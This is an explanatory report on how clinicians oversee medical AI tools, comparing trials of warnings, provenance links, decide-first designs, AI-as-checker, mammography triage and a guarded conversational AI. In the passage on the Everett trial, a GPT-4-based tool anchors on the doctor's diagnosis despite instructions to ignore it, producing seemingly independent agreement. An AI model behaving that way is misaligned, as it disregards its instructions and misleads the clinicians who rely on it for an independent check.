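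Every doctor said they would be responsible if a patient came to harm, and most of the actors agreed. The researchers also asked other clinicians to review transcripts of the consultations, as a rough imitation of the Bolam test. Only 45 percent of these reviewers' answers (30 of 67) named the clinician as responsible, while others named the hospital or said it would depend on the kind of harm.

Lawton and colleagues conclude that AI tools should give clinicians information but no recommendations until the United Kingdom reforms product liability. They argue that doctors would otherwise become "liability sinks", held liable for harm from the AI's recommendations. They also fear "algorithmic deference", in which a doctor follows advice they consider second-best in order to protect themselves. Unlike automation bias, this does not require the doctor to trust the machine. They make an exception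 for hospitals whose contracts require the supplier to share the cost of harm from the tool's recommendations.

### Comfortable is not the same as safe

The study is good evidence of what these doctors found comfortable, but much weaker evidence about safety. Each doctor tried only half of the models, so some probably never used Model 3. Lawton and colleagues support the general preference for Model 3 with quotations rather than a count, and they do not report how often doctors followed the wrong advice under each model. One doctor who saw the statistics had "no reason to doubt" them because they were all familiar numbers, so that doctor could quite easily miss a wrong number that looked plausible.

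Some of the published figures are also inconsistent. There were 13 actors, but the breakdown lists five men and seven women. The number of outside reviewers is 28 in one place and 27 in another. The percentages given for how often doctors in each specialty told patients about the AI are for the consultations in which they did not. These discrepancies don't change the main findings, but they are a reason not to rely heavily on any single percentage.

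A larger problem for the proposal is that information can work like a recommendation. If the screen shows an 80 percent risk of sepsis and the doctor sends the patient home, the doctor will have about as much to explain in court as one who rejected a recommendation to admit. One participant described disagreeing with the AI as "unpleasant", and the quotation is labelled Model 3, which made no recommendations. Unless the label is another mistake, the information alone felt like advice to this participant.

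Hospitals can also turn information into an instruction, as happened in Nevada when a sepsis alert led a charge nurse to order fluids under the protocol. Lawton and colleagues therefore warn hospitals against connecting a diagnostic tool to guidelines that prescribe the next step.

Risk estimates can bias clinicians too. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes a simulation in which 20 radiology residents assessed invented breast cancer cases with AI risk estimates. The more senior residents had about 90 percent lower odds of automation bias, although the size of that gap is uncertain with so few participants. A hospital that switches off recommendations but keeps the risk scores may therefore do little to protect its least experienced staff from bias.

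### What patients could lose without recommendations

Withholding recommendations could harm patients if the software chooses better treatments than their doctors do. Patients would lose that benefit until Parliament changed the law, even though the legal problem is mainly about who pays when something goes wrong.

*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared showing clinicians information alone with showing them information and a recommendation. Thirty-five clinicians from six health systems worked through 12 simulated cases of seriously injured children, with limited time to decide whether each child needed a blood transfusion and whether they needed a neurosurgical procedure. In some cases the clinicians had no AI. In others, a screen summarised the facts as they arrived, and in the rest it also showed a risk prediction and a recommendation at the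 end. The researchers made a quarter of the recommendations wrong.

When the AI showed clinicians both information and a recommendation, the odds of a correct decision were 1.80 times as high as with no AI (confidence interval 1.21 to 2.70). With information alone, they were 1.26 times as high (0.79 to 1.98), which could easily be chance. The difference between the two AI displays could also be chance, so the experiment does not establish that the recommendation added anything. Neither display made the clinicians slower.

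The recommendations also changed few answers directly. In about a third of the decisions that came with a recommendation, the clinician had moved on before it appeared. Clinicians changed a wrong answer to the right one 15 times after seeing a correct recommendation, and changed a right answer to a wrong one only twice after seeing a wrong recommendation. These changes are too few to explain the whole benefit, but they suggest that a late recommendation can lead clinicians to reconsider without misleading many of them.

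Some evidence from real care also supports this. The language model in the Kenyan clinics gave diagnostic and treatment suggestions during consultations, and University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* reports that clinicians made better decisions with it. The trial found no significant difference in patients' short-term outcomes.

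A general ban on recommendations is hard to justify on this evidence. A hospital could decide for each tool whether to show them, by running its seeded error test once with the recommendation and once with only the information. If wrong recommendations do more harm than correct ones do good, the hospital can switch off recommendations for that task.

### Links from each statement to its source

Clinicians reviewing an AI summary or drafted note spend much of their time finding the evidence for it. *Sentence-Level Provenance for AI Medical Record Summarization in a Click-to-Inspect Interface* (Parambath, Pulpo and Hartman, 2026) describes software meant to shorten this search. When a clinician clicks on a sentence in the AI summary, the software opens the original note beside it, scrolls to the closest matching sentence and highlights it. Forty-six participants, from medical students to senior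 doctors, tried this on invented records and gave it an average usability score of 86 out of 100.

That score is high, but the researchers did not measure whether anyone caught more errors. Some of them also work for Abstractive Health, which develops AI summaries.

The highlighted sentence is weaker evidence than it appears. The software converts sentences into numbers that represent their meaning, compares them, and labels a summary sentence "verified" if the similarity is at least 0.70. But "the patient is allergic to penicillin" and "the patient is not allergic to penicillin" are very similar sentences with opposite meanings, so the software could treat one as verifying the other. *VERGE* (2026), a paper about finding symptoms of bowel cancer in clinical notes, warns that a system can look highly trustworthy because its citations are real, even when they do not support its claims.

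A model's references to medical research can themselves be incorrect. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* found that only 49 percent of the model's references had fully correct details. It did not check whether the correct references supported the advice, so the share that a doctor could use may be lower.

A link can also lead to a sentence that was true at a different time. *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments* reports that some AI summaries presented a long-standing condition as a new complaint, or an old test result as one from the current visit. A doctor who clicks the link will find the result in the record and may accept it as current. Showing the source's date beside each linked statement would make this mistake much easier to notice.

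Even good links don't necessarily save time. In *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*, Verma, Alsentzer and colleagues (2025) asked eight doctors to answer 19 questions about each of eight patients with heart failure. For some patients the doctors had only the record, and for others they also had an AI summary with references to the original notes. With the summary, they averaged 9.5 minutes per patient and answered 87 percent of the questions correctly. Without it, they averaged 10.3 minutes and answered 88 percent correctly. Both differences could easily be due to chance. Seven of the eight doctors still believed the summaries would save them time.

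When the doctors had a summary, they relied on it alone for 69.5 percent of the questions, without going back to the record, even though they valued the references. This may be partly because the references were at the bottom of the summary. Some doctors asked for references that would appear when they pointed at a sentence.

Making evidence easy to find may not save time for doctors who check everything. In a pilot described in *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three doctors reviewed 24 AI-drafted reports, with each section of text beside the chart it described. They could find the evidence quickly, but their reviews took as long as before because they still had to verify the whole report.

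Suppose a drafted note contains 40 statements, and clicking on each one and comparing it with its source takes five seconds. Checking them all takes 200 seconds. A clinician with 45 seconds per note, as in the clinic described earlier, can check only nine.

The software could help by opening the nine that matter most. Fox and colleagues found that most of the serious errors in AI scribes' notes fell into a few places, and they advise clinicians to check these before signing:

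- allergies and medicines, including doses
- physical examinations that could not have taken place in that consultation
- the patient's name and sex, if the record did not supply them
- the diagnosis that the doctor told the patient, which the note may omit
- tests or prescriptions that the doctor only proposed but the note records as done

Clinicians who choose what to check will probably click on whatever looks odd. But Fox and colleagues point out that an invented date looks like a sign of careful work, so reviewers may be least likely to suspect it.

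Omissions need a different display, because a missing sentence has no link to click. A designer could list the parts of the conversation that have no counterpart in the note. None of these studies tested such a list, and it would be useful only if the software could leave out small talk.

### Warnings that an output may be wrong

Software can also direct a reviewer's attention by marking the outputs most likely to be wrong. In *VERGE*, the model's uncertainty reflected real ambiguity in the clinical notes. This uncertainty was too imprecise to correct errors automatically, but useful for choosing which claims a person should recheck.

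A more specific warning shows the reviewer what is wrong. *DIASENTINEL* (2026) describes a system for assessing diabetes risk that compares its written report with the patient's data. A panel stays closed if every check passes and opens if one fails. In a demonstration, the researchers altered a report to say that a patient's blood glucose was rising when the record showed it was stable. The panel displayed the two versions together, so that a doctor could resolve the discrepancy in seconds.

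The best evidence that warnings help doctors comes from *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 randomised trial by Qazi and colleagues, who also ran the 2025 trial of flawed ChatGPT advice. Seventy-two doctors with AI training assessed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained serious planted errors. The control group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw a notice about ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, and a traffic light with a numerical rating for each recommendation.

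Three language models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the average determined the colour. The trial's registration gives the rules:

- red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy
- orange if it was above that level but below 100 percent
- green only if it was 100 percent

Doctors who saw the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). In the 2025 trial, wrong advice in half the cases had lowered doctors' scores by about 14 points, so such warnings might recover roughly half of the loss. This comparison is loose because the trials used different models and participants. The true gain could also be as small as 1.4 points.

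The score covers all of a doctor's reasoning, including the evidence they cited and the next steps they proposed, so it is not a detection rate. The doctors saw the notice and the traffic light together, so the overall result cannot show which of them helped.

The trial was probably also a favourable test for the traffic light. Other language models may spot an error that a researcher planted more easily than one that models tend to make themselves. GPT-5.1 was rating advice from its own family of models, and all three raters may have learned the same mistake from similar training data. If so, they could be confident about a wrong recommendation, and the light would not turn red.

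The light is green only when the three models' average confidence is 100 percent, which requires complete confidence from all three. Much correct advice would therefore probably get an orange light, and doctors can learn little from a light that is nearly always orange.

### When the warning is wrong

A false warning wastes time and may persuade a clinician to abandon correct advice. A missing warning can be more dangerous, because clinicians who are used to warnings may look less carefully when they don't see one. The overall result of the 2026 trial combines the three colours, but Qazi and colleagues also planned to compare them, which should help show how doctors respond to each signal.

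Some arithmetic shows how good a warning has to be. Let *s* be the share of wrong outputs that trigger a warning. Clinicians catch a share *a* of the errors that carry a warning and a share *b* of those that don't. With no warning system at all, they would catch a share *d*. The warnings help them catch more errors only if

*s* × *a* + (1 − *s*) × *b* > *d*

Suppose clinicians catch 40 percent of an AI's errors without any warnings. With a system that flags possible errors, they catch 70 percent of the errors it flags but only 20 percent of the rest, because they take the absence of a warning to mean the output is correct. The system then improves overall detection only if it flags more than 40 percent of errors. Flagging 80 percent would raise the detection rate to 60 percent, but flagging 30 percent would lower it to 35 percent, and patients would be safer without the system.

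When errors are rare, false warnings can outnumber justified ones. If 50 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, and the system flags 80 percent of the wrong outputs and 10 percent of the correct ones, it produces 40 justified warnings and 95 false ones. At three minutes each, the false warnings take almost five hours to investigate. Clinicians who find that seven warnings in ten are false will probably start to ignore them, and *a* will fall.

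A hospital's seeded error test should therefore show some planted errors without a warning and some correct outputs with one. Otherwise the test will measure only how well people follow warnings that are always right.

### Several options instead of one answer

The best test of showing doctors several possible diagnoses, with the evidence for and against each, had discouraging results. The format seems sensible because doctors normally consider several diagnoses before settling on one. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* reports an experiment in which 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases. Some had no AI, and the rest saw advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats. The table shows how often the radiologists adopted GPT-4's diagnosis, or the first one when it listed several. The rates are given as ranges because they varied with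 whether the accompanying explanation was correct.

| Format of the advice | GPT-4's diagnosis was right | Radiologists followed it when right | Radiologists followed it when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Five diagnoses in order of likelihood, with reasons | 65% | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 91–94% | 30% |

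Radiologists who saw five options were far more likely to follow a wrong answer. The researchers suggest that a list of options looks complete, so radiologists stop looking for a diagnosis that isn't on it.

Of the three formats, step-by-step reasoning produced the clearest gain. Radiologists who saw it were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those with no AI (confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2). A radiologist can compare each step with the image and the patient's history, and a step that doesn't fit is a reason to doubt the conclusion.

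But GPT-4 was wrong in only four to seven of the 20 cases in each format, and not always the same ones, so a few unusual patients could account for much of the difference in the last column. GPT-4 also gave better answers when it reasoned step by step. Among the cases where all three formats were equally right or equally wrong, step-by-step reasoning no longer had a significant advantage. Some of its benefit may therefore have come from better advice rather than better checking.

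The experiment also partly supports the objection to withholding recommendations. GPT-4 alone outperformed every group of radiologists, including those who saw its reasoning, and much stronger models have since replaced it.

The first item in a ranked list is still a recommendation. Some researchers propose "evaluative AI", which helps people test their own hypotheses. A doctor who suspected heart failure could ask for the evidence for and against it without seeing the software's preferred diagnosis. Mastrianni and colleagues cite an experiment in which people making decisions about nutrition learned more when they saw only AI explanations than when they had no AI, but recommendations shown after they had decided did not help them learn. The participants were users of a crowdsourcing site, so the result may not apply to experienced doctors.

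### Making the clinician decide first

To prevent anchoring, software can also slow the clinician down on purpose, by delaying its output or asking for a provisional decision first. Researchers call this cognitive forcing.

In the studies that Mastrianni and colleagues reviewed, such pauses could make people less willing to accept AI advice, whether it was right or wrong. So a pause, like any other check, does more good when the advice is often wrong. Suppose a pause raises the share of wrong recommendations that doctors reject from 40 to 60 percent, and the share of correct ones they override from 3 to 6 percent. If 200 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, doctors catch 40 more errors and override 24 more correct recommendations. If only 20 are wrong, they catch 4 more errors and override about 29 more correct recommendations.

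Clinicians who decide before seeing the AI's result may still not take a careful second look. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents assessed mammograms first and could revise their answers after seeing the AI's result. Some changed their classification because the AI had pointed out something they had missed. But when they changed only how confident they were, it was mainly because they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement, so they could become surer of an answer without examining the image again. In the German heart-sound experiment, by contrast, those who answered first lost confidence.

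Pauses also take time. Adding a 20-second pause to each of 60 notes uses up 20 of the 45 minutes that a clinic's staff have for checking. Mastrianni and colleagues describe an experiment under time pressure in which people who saw the AI's recommendation first answered faster than those who decided first, and about as accurately. The participants were not medical experts, but the result is a reason to test pauses before adding them to urgent work.

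Clinicians may not accept the extra steps. Users have rated systems with forced pauses as less useful, and ophthalmologists in another study disliked having to justify certain decisions to the software. A doctor in a hurry can also get past the pause by entering the first diagnosis that comes to mind. Hospitals should probably reserve forced pauses for decisions that are serious, not urgent, and often difficult for the AI.

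In the trauma experiment, the recommendation appeared only after clinicians had heard all the facts, so they often decided first without being forced to pause. One emergency doctor said a conflicting recommendation was useful even if it was wrong, "because it forces me to stop and think". Showing the recommendation after the facts suits cases in which information arrives gradually. In radiology, the software can analyse a scan before the radiologist opens it, so a hospital that wants an independent first reading has to hide the AI's marks until the radiologist has recorded that reading.

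## Which divisions of work between clinician and AI give the human a job that can be done?

A better display does not change the basic task if clinicians still have to find rare errors in the software's work. Hospitals can also divide the work differently. Lawton and colleagues' six consultation models differ mainly in what the AI gives the doctor, but other researchers have changed who works first, who checks whom, and which cases a person sees.

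The division of work affects what happens when the clinician misses an error. If a doctor approves a wrong AI-written note, the error goes into the record. If the doctor writes the note and then ignores a correct alert about it, the patient gets the care they would have had without the software.

### Software that checks the clinician

Penda Health runs the Kenyan primary care clinics mentioned earlier. Clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship, see most of the patients. Penda's tool, AI Consult, reads the record in the background. Whenever a clinician fills in a field such as the diagnosis and moves on, the software sends the record so far to GPT-4o, which returns one of three colours, on average in under three seconds:

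- green if it has no concerns
- yellow for a moderate concern, which the clinician can open or ignore
- red for a serious one, which the clinician must read and acknowledge before continuing

Even after a red alert, the clinician can leave the decision unchanged.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits at 15 clinics, where a random half of the clinicians had an AI decision support tool. Independent physicians rated a sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had used the tool. Clinicians with the tool made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors.

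Many errors remained. The published figures imply that the raters found a diagnostic error in about 35 percent of visits without the tool and 29 percent with it, and a treatment error in about 57 percent without it and 49 percent with it. These rates are uncertain because two physicians who rated the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and helped analyse it.

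A clinician who uses AI Consult has to recognise wrong alerts, usually with the patient still in the room. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes how Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, thought a four-month-old boy had a cold. The tool showed a yellow alert about his raised heart rate, with a suggestion to check his heart. Njeri listened with a stethoscope, heard a whoosh and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. Njeri finds the tool's recommendations helpful about half the time and seldom wrong.

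Penda had to work out when the software should interrupt clinicians. In early tests, it checked the record only when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take it back. The first version also showed nothing when it found no problem, so clinicians waited in case an alert was coming. Penda added a green tick for these cases.

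The software also gave too many alerts. It gave red alerts for gaps in the patient's history that few Penda clinicians would normally have filled, and acknowledging one alert could set off another. Penda raised the alert threshold and fixed the loop, but some clinicians still complained of alert fatigue, the tendency to ignore alerts when they are frequent. One said that the tool marked injections red even when the notes recorded that the patient was vomiting and could not keep medicine down.

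At first the alerts changed little. In 35 to 40 percent of visits, the last alert on at least one part of the record was still red, and the rate was similar for clinicians who could not see the alerts. Penda then coached its staff and told each clinician how their rate compared with their colleagues'. The rate fell to 20 percent among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40 percent among the others. Treatment errors fell by 4 percent in the first month, which could be chance, compared with 13 percent afterwards.

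This coaching has its own risk, because a clinician whose employer ranks them by how many red alerts they resolve has a reason to follow an alert that is wrong.

Over the study, the share of visits in which the clinician's first attempt triggered a red alert also fell from 45 to 35 percent in the group with the tool, while it stayed at 45 to 50 percent in the other group. The clinicians with the tool may have learned to avoid common mistakes, which would be the opposite of the loss of skill that worries Bainbridge. They may also have learned what to type to keep the alert from turning red.

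### What the randomised trial added

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports the randomised trial mentioned earlier, of 9,691 patients. Penda did not add incentives to use the tool during the trial. Treatment failed in 2.2 percent of patients whose clinician had AI Consult and 2.0 percent of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45 percent lower to 8 percent higher. According to NPR, a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference, because treatment rarely fails in primary care.

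The trial did find that experts who reviewed the records of 2,000 visits were more likely to consider the diagnosis and the treatment plan appropriate when the clinician had the tool.

Experts also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. They judged about 92 percent of them safe and appropriate and about 4 percent unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5 percent of cases, partly in 57.3 percent and not at all in 23.2 percent. The experts thought the clinicians' response was justified in only 28.4 percent of cases. In this trial, clinicians ignored good advice far more often than they could have followed bad advice. But the expert review described earlier found that bad advice still did some damage at Penda.

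A green light can also mislead. In the study by Korom and colleagues, raters found a diagnostic error in 20.5 percent of visits where the last diagnosis light was green, and a treatment error in 33.6 percent of visits where the treatment light was green. If clinicians start to assume that green means no error, they may catch fewer of their own mistakes than they did without the tool.

It is unclear whether the tool makes visits longer. In the first study, the typical visit took 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it, which would add more than an hour to a day with 20 patients. In the randomised trial, the typical visit took 11 minutes in both groups.

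### Before or after the clinician's own opinion

AI Consult comments on decisions the clinician has already made. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested whether that order matters, in a simulation with 70 American doctors. Each had an hour to work through up to six written cases. Twenty-seven doctors saw an analysis by a customised version of GPT-4 before giving their own. The other 43 gave their own first, then pasted it into the software and could revise it. In both groups, the software could also compare the two analyses, point out where they differed and criticise each diagnosis.

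| Who answered | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors without AI | 75% |
| Doctors who saw the AI's analysis second | 82% |
| Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

(The paper's abstract gives 90 percent for the AI alone, which appears to be the median.)

Both groups did significantly better than doctors without AI. But the 75 percent comes from the first answers of the 43 doctors who later revised them. Some of their improvement may have come from looking at the case again, and no group took a second look without AI.

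The three-point difference between the two orders could easily be chance. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, doctors who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher (confidence interval 1.1 to 16). They took about ten and a half minutes per case and the others took eleven and a half, but this difference was not statistically significant.

This seems to contradict the worry about anchoring, but the AI was better than the doctors at these cases, so doctors who leaned on it would have gained. The trial had no planted errors, so it cannot show which order helps doctors resist wrong advice. When doctors revised their answers after seeing the AI's, their scores on the diagnosis and next steps rose in 36 percent of cases and fell in 8 percent. That balance could be worse with a weaker AI or more unusual patients.

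The doctor's job in both groups was to judge between two analyses, using a case description that contained all the evidence. That makes some errors easy to catch. One doctor noticed that the software had described a patient as having a fever when the recorded temperature was 99.6°F (37.6°C), and its reply acknowledged the error.

The trial also found that the AI anchored on the doctor's answer. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48 percent of the time when the doctor had answered first, but only 3 percent of the time when the AI had. This happened even though the AI had instructions to ignore the doctor's answer. A doctor who wrongly suspects pneumonia could therefore get what looks like independent agreement. A hospital can avoid this by having the software analyse the case before it receives the doctor's answer, and show its result only once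 the doctor has answered.

### One radiologist or two

European screening programmes usually have two radiologists read every mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial used AI to decide which women needed the second reading (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*). The software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read the roughly 7 percent that scored 10. The software also flagged the riskiest 1 percent or so, and radiologists were told to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

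Radiologists could see the score from the start but were told to turn on the software's marks only after reading the images themselves. The researchers wanted the score to influence radiologists through the effect of rarity that Evans and colleagues measured. A high score was meant to make them search harder, and a low one to discourage unnecessary recalls.

The trial randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to this arrangement or to ordinary double reading. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results, including interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a normal screening result and the next round.

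| Result | With AI | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of these cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

With AI support, radiologists found more cancers with 44 percent fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* also reports 12 percent fewer interval cancers, 82 compared with 93. That difference could be due to chance, since the confidence interval runs from 35 percent fewer to 18 percent more. The result does show that AI did not make interval cancers much more common, which is what the trial was designed to test.

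Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Many of the extra cancers might have been found at the next screening round, and some might never have caused harm. Reassuringly, the AI group did not have more of the lowest-grade early tumours, which are the most likely to be harmless.

Radiologists in this arrangement have to find cancers and dismiss the software's false alarms, using the images and any symptoms the woman has reported. Despite their instructions, they recalled only 38.9 percent of the women with the special flag, dismissing about 400 of 655 such warnings. The recall figures do not show how many of those women had cancer.

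The main remaining risk is a cancer in an examination with a low score, because only one person reads it. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, a retrospective study, tested the same version of the software on older examinations. About 13 percent of the cancers found at screening and 55 percent of the interval cancers had scored below 10. Under the MASAI rule, only one person would have read those examinations. With a newer version, the figure for cancers found at screening fell to 6.5 percent, but the figure for interval cancers hardly changed.

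The trial tested the scores, the marks and the reduced reading together, so it does not show that a programme could safely drop the second reader without the marks. Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* notes that the trial took place in one country, with one AI system and fairly experienced radiologists. The software also failed to analyse 342 examinations, which then had ordinary double reading. A programme that had let half of its radiologists go would struggle to provide double reading during a long outage.

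### A safety net after the first reading

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes the German PRAIM study, which tested a different arrangement. Two radiologists still read every mammogram, and the software tagged more than half of the examinations as normal. The software also had a "safety net" for the most suspicious examinations. If a radiologist cleared one, an alert marked the suspicious area, and the radiologist had to accept or reject the alert.

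Among 260,739 women in the AI group, radiologists saw this alert 2,233 times, or once in about 117 examinations. They accepted 1,077 of the alerts. Further discussion led to the recall of 541 women, 204 of whom had cancer. The study counts these cancers as ones that radiologists would otherwise have missed.

This is a much more manageable job than looking for unspecified errors in every output. The radiologist has already read the images, the alert shows where to look again, and alerts are rare enough that the radiologist has time to check each one. Radiologists typically spent 99 seconds on an examination with an alert, compared with 30 seconds on one with neither an alert nor a normal tag.

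Radiologists using AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, after statistical adjustment. This was a gain of 17.6 percent (confidence interval 5.7 to 30.8), and they did not recall more women. More than half of the gain came from ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form of breast cancer that does not always become dangerous.

PRAIM involved real patients but was not randomised. Radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the AI viewer, and some used it mainly for examinations already tagged as normal. The researchers had to change their planned analysis to correct for this. Some of them work for Vara, which makes the software.

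The safety net can fail if radiologists wrongly reject its alerts, or if they come to rely on it and read less carefully the first time. They rejected 1,156 alerts, and only later follow-up can show how many of those women had cancer. The normal tag could also encourage less careful reading, since radiologists typically spent only 16 seconds on an examination that had one. The researchers acknowledge that the tag may exploit automation bias, which they consider useful for avoiding needless recalls. Radiologists still found 20 cancers among the women tagged as normal.

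*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a study in which two radiologists read each examination without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score passed a threshold, the examination went to a group discussion even when both radiologists had cleared it. This prevents the software from influencing the first readings, but leaves the group to decide about something that neither radiologist had noticed.

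### Handing over the uncertain cases

Deferral means that the AI settles the cases it is confident about and passes the others to a clinician. The simplest method uses a score and two thresholds. The system reports "normal" below the lower threshold and "suspicious" above the upper one, and a clinician decides the cases in between. Developers choose the thresholds by testing the system on old cases with known outcomes. PRAIM's software had this structure, although radiologists still read all the images. One model tagged examinations as normal and was tuned to miss as few cancers as possible. Another triggered the safety net and was tuned to avoid false alarms.

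A system can also take the clinician's abilities into account. Everett and colleagues describe research by Wilder and colleagues on breast cancer that has spread to lymph nodes. Wilder's team trained software to do best where pathologists do worst, and to learn when to pass a case to a pathologist.

An invented example shows why dividing cases by difficulty can work. Suppose 800 of 1,000 cases are easy and 200 are hard. The AI gets 99 percent of the easy cases and 70 percent of the hard ones right, while a doctor gets 97 percent and 80 percent right. Alone, the AI gets 932 cases right and the doctor gets 936. If the AI handles the easy cases and the doctor handles the hard ones, together they get 952 right.

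However, the doctor's accuracy appears to fall from 93.6 to 80 percent, even though the doctor is as good as before. A hospital that compared the two figures might wrongly conclude that its doctors had become careless. It could also give them too little time to read each examination. In PRAIM, radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on examinations tagged as normal and 67 seconds on the others. The tagged examinations made up 59 percent of the total in the AI group but, at those speeds, only about 46 percent of the reading time. Radiologists who read only the remaining examinations would need more time for each one and would lose the easy cases that give them a rest.

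But radiologists might miss a smaller share of the cancers in the harder mix, because cancer is less rare there. About 6 in every 1,000 women in PRAIM's AI group had cancer, compared with about 16 in every 1,000 of those without a normal tag.

Deferral fails when the AI is wrong but confident. In the invented example, the AI gets eight easy cases wrong and no clinician sees them. Clinicians cannot be expected to catch these errors, so safety depends on how well the AI's confidence predicts whether it is right.

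The PRAIM researchers calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the examinations tagged as normal, which made up more than half of the total. The cancer detection rate would still have been 16.7 percent higher than with ordinary double reading, and the recall rate 15 percent lower. In the AI group, radiologists had recalled 1,905 women whose examinations were tagged as normal and found cancer in 20 of them. Leaving these examinations unread would have spared almost 1,900 women an unnecessary recall but left 20 cancers undiagnosed at that screening. The researchers did not test this arrangement, and radiologists who knew they were seeing only the difficult cases might have behaved differently.

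### The AI takes the history and a doctor decides later

*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a system Google built for delayed review. It is a guarded version of AMIE, Google's experimental AI for medical conversations. The system asks a patient about their symptoms in a text chat, forms a list of possible diagnoses and asks further questions to narrow it down. It is not allowed to tell the patient what it suspects or recommend a treatment. A second AI program checks every reply and removes any such advice.

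After the conversation, the system writes a structured note with a proposed diagnosis and plan, and drafts a message to the patient. A doctor later sees the note and the draft beside the full transcript. The doctor can edit them and send the message, or arrange to speak to the patient. The patient receives no advice until the doctor has made that choice.

The researchers tested this in 60 scenarios with actors as patients. A group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants and a group of less experienced doctors took histories under the same restrictions as the AI. The AI did better than both groups at taking the history, writing the note, and proposing diagnoses and plans, and the final decisions after a doctor's review were also better. But clinicians aren't used to taking a history by text without being allowed to give any advice, and the researchers say the study probably underestimates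 what they can do.

Review also took less time than a full consultation by a doctor, but the consultation times came from earlier research, so the comparison is rough. Doctors would save less time if they often asked to speak to the patient, as they did in the Shared CAIRE project.

The reviewing doctor has to find errors in the note, the diagnosis and the plan. This is easier than checking an ordinary AI-written note because the doctor can read what the patient wrote in the transcript, and can choose a quiet moment to do it. But the doctor cannot examine the patient or see that they look ill, and has to notice without help that the AI never asked about, say, chest pain. In one example from the study, the AI's note did not mention that the patient might need hospital care. The doctor also reads the proposed diagnosis before forming an opinion, which risks anchoring. A hospital could reduce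 this risk by showing the transcript first.

Another risk is delay. Two hours is too long to wait for a review if a patient describes symptoms of a heart attack, so the system needs a way to send urgent cases to a person immediately. Better average decisions also do not show how often the reviewing doctors caught a dangerous draft. Measuring that would require deliberately putting errors into drafts and counting how many the doctors catch.

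### Comparing the arrangements

AI Consult, MASAI and PRAIM have the strongest evidence because they involved real patients. Their results mostly show how well clinicians and software did together rather than what share of the software's errors the clinicians caught.

| Arrangement | What the clinician must detect | Evidence and time | What can still go wrong | Tested in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI checks the clinician's decisions (AI Consult) | Wrong alerts | The patient, during a visit of about 11 to 16 minutes | Clinicians ignore good alerts or trust a green light | Patient care, randomised |
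| AI gives an opinion before or after the clinician | Errors in either analysis | A written case, about 11 minutes | The clinician or the AI anchors on the other's answer | Simulation, randomised |
| AI score decides between one and two readers (MASAI) | Cancers and false AI marks | Images and reported symptoms, within a normal reading | Only one person looks for a cancer with a low score | Patient care, randomised |
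| AI alert after the radiologist's reading (PRAIM) | A missed cancer in a marked area | The marked images, typically 99 seconds | Radiologists reject correct alerts or rely on the safety net | Patient care, not randomised |
| AI settles confident cases and defers the rest | Disease in the harder cases | The usual evidence, but more time per case | Nobody sees the AI's confident errors | Calculation from PRAIM data |
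| AI takes the history and a doctor decides later (guarded AMIE) | Errors and omissions in the note and plan | A transcript but no examination, at a time the doctor chooses | The AI omits a question, or an urgent patient waits | Simulation, randomised |

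## When should patients not depend on a clinician checking each case?

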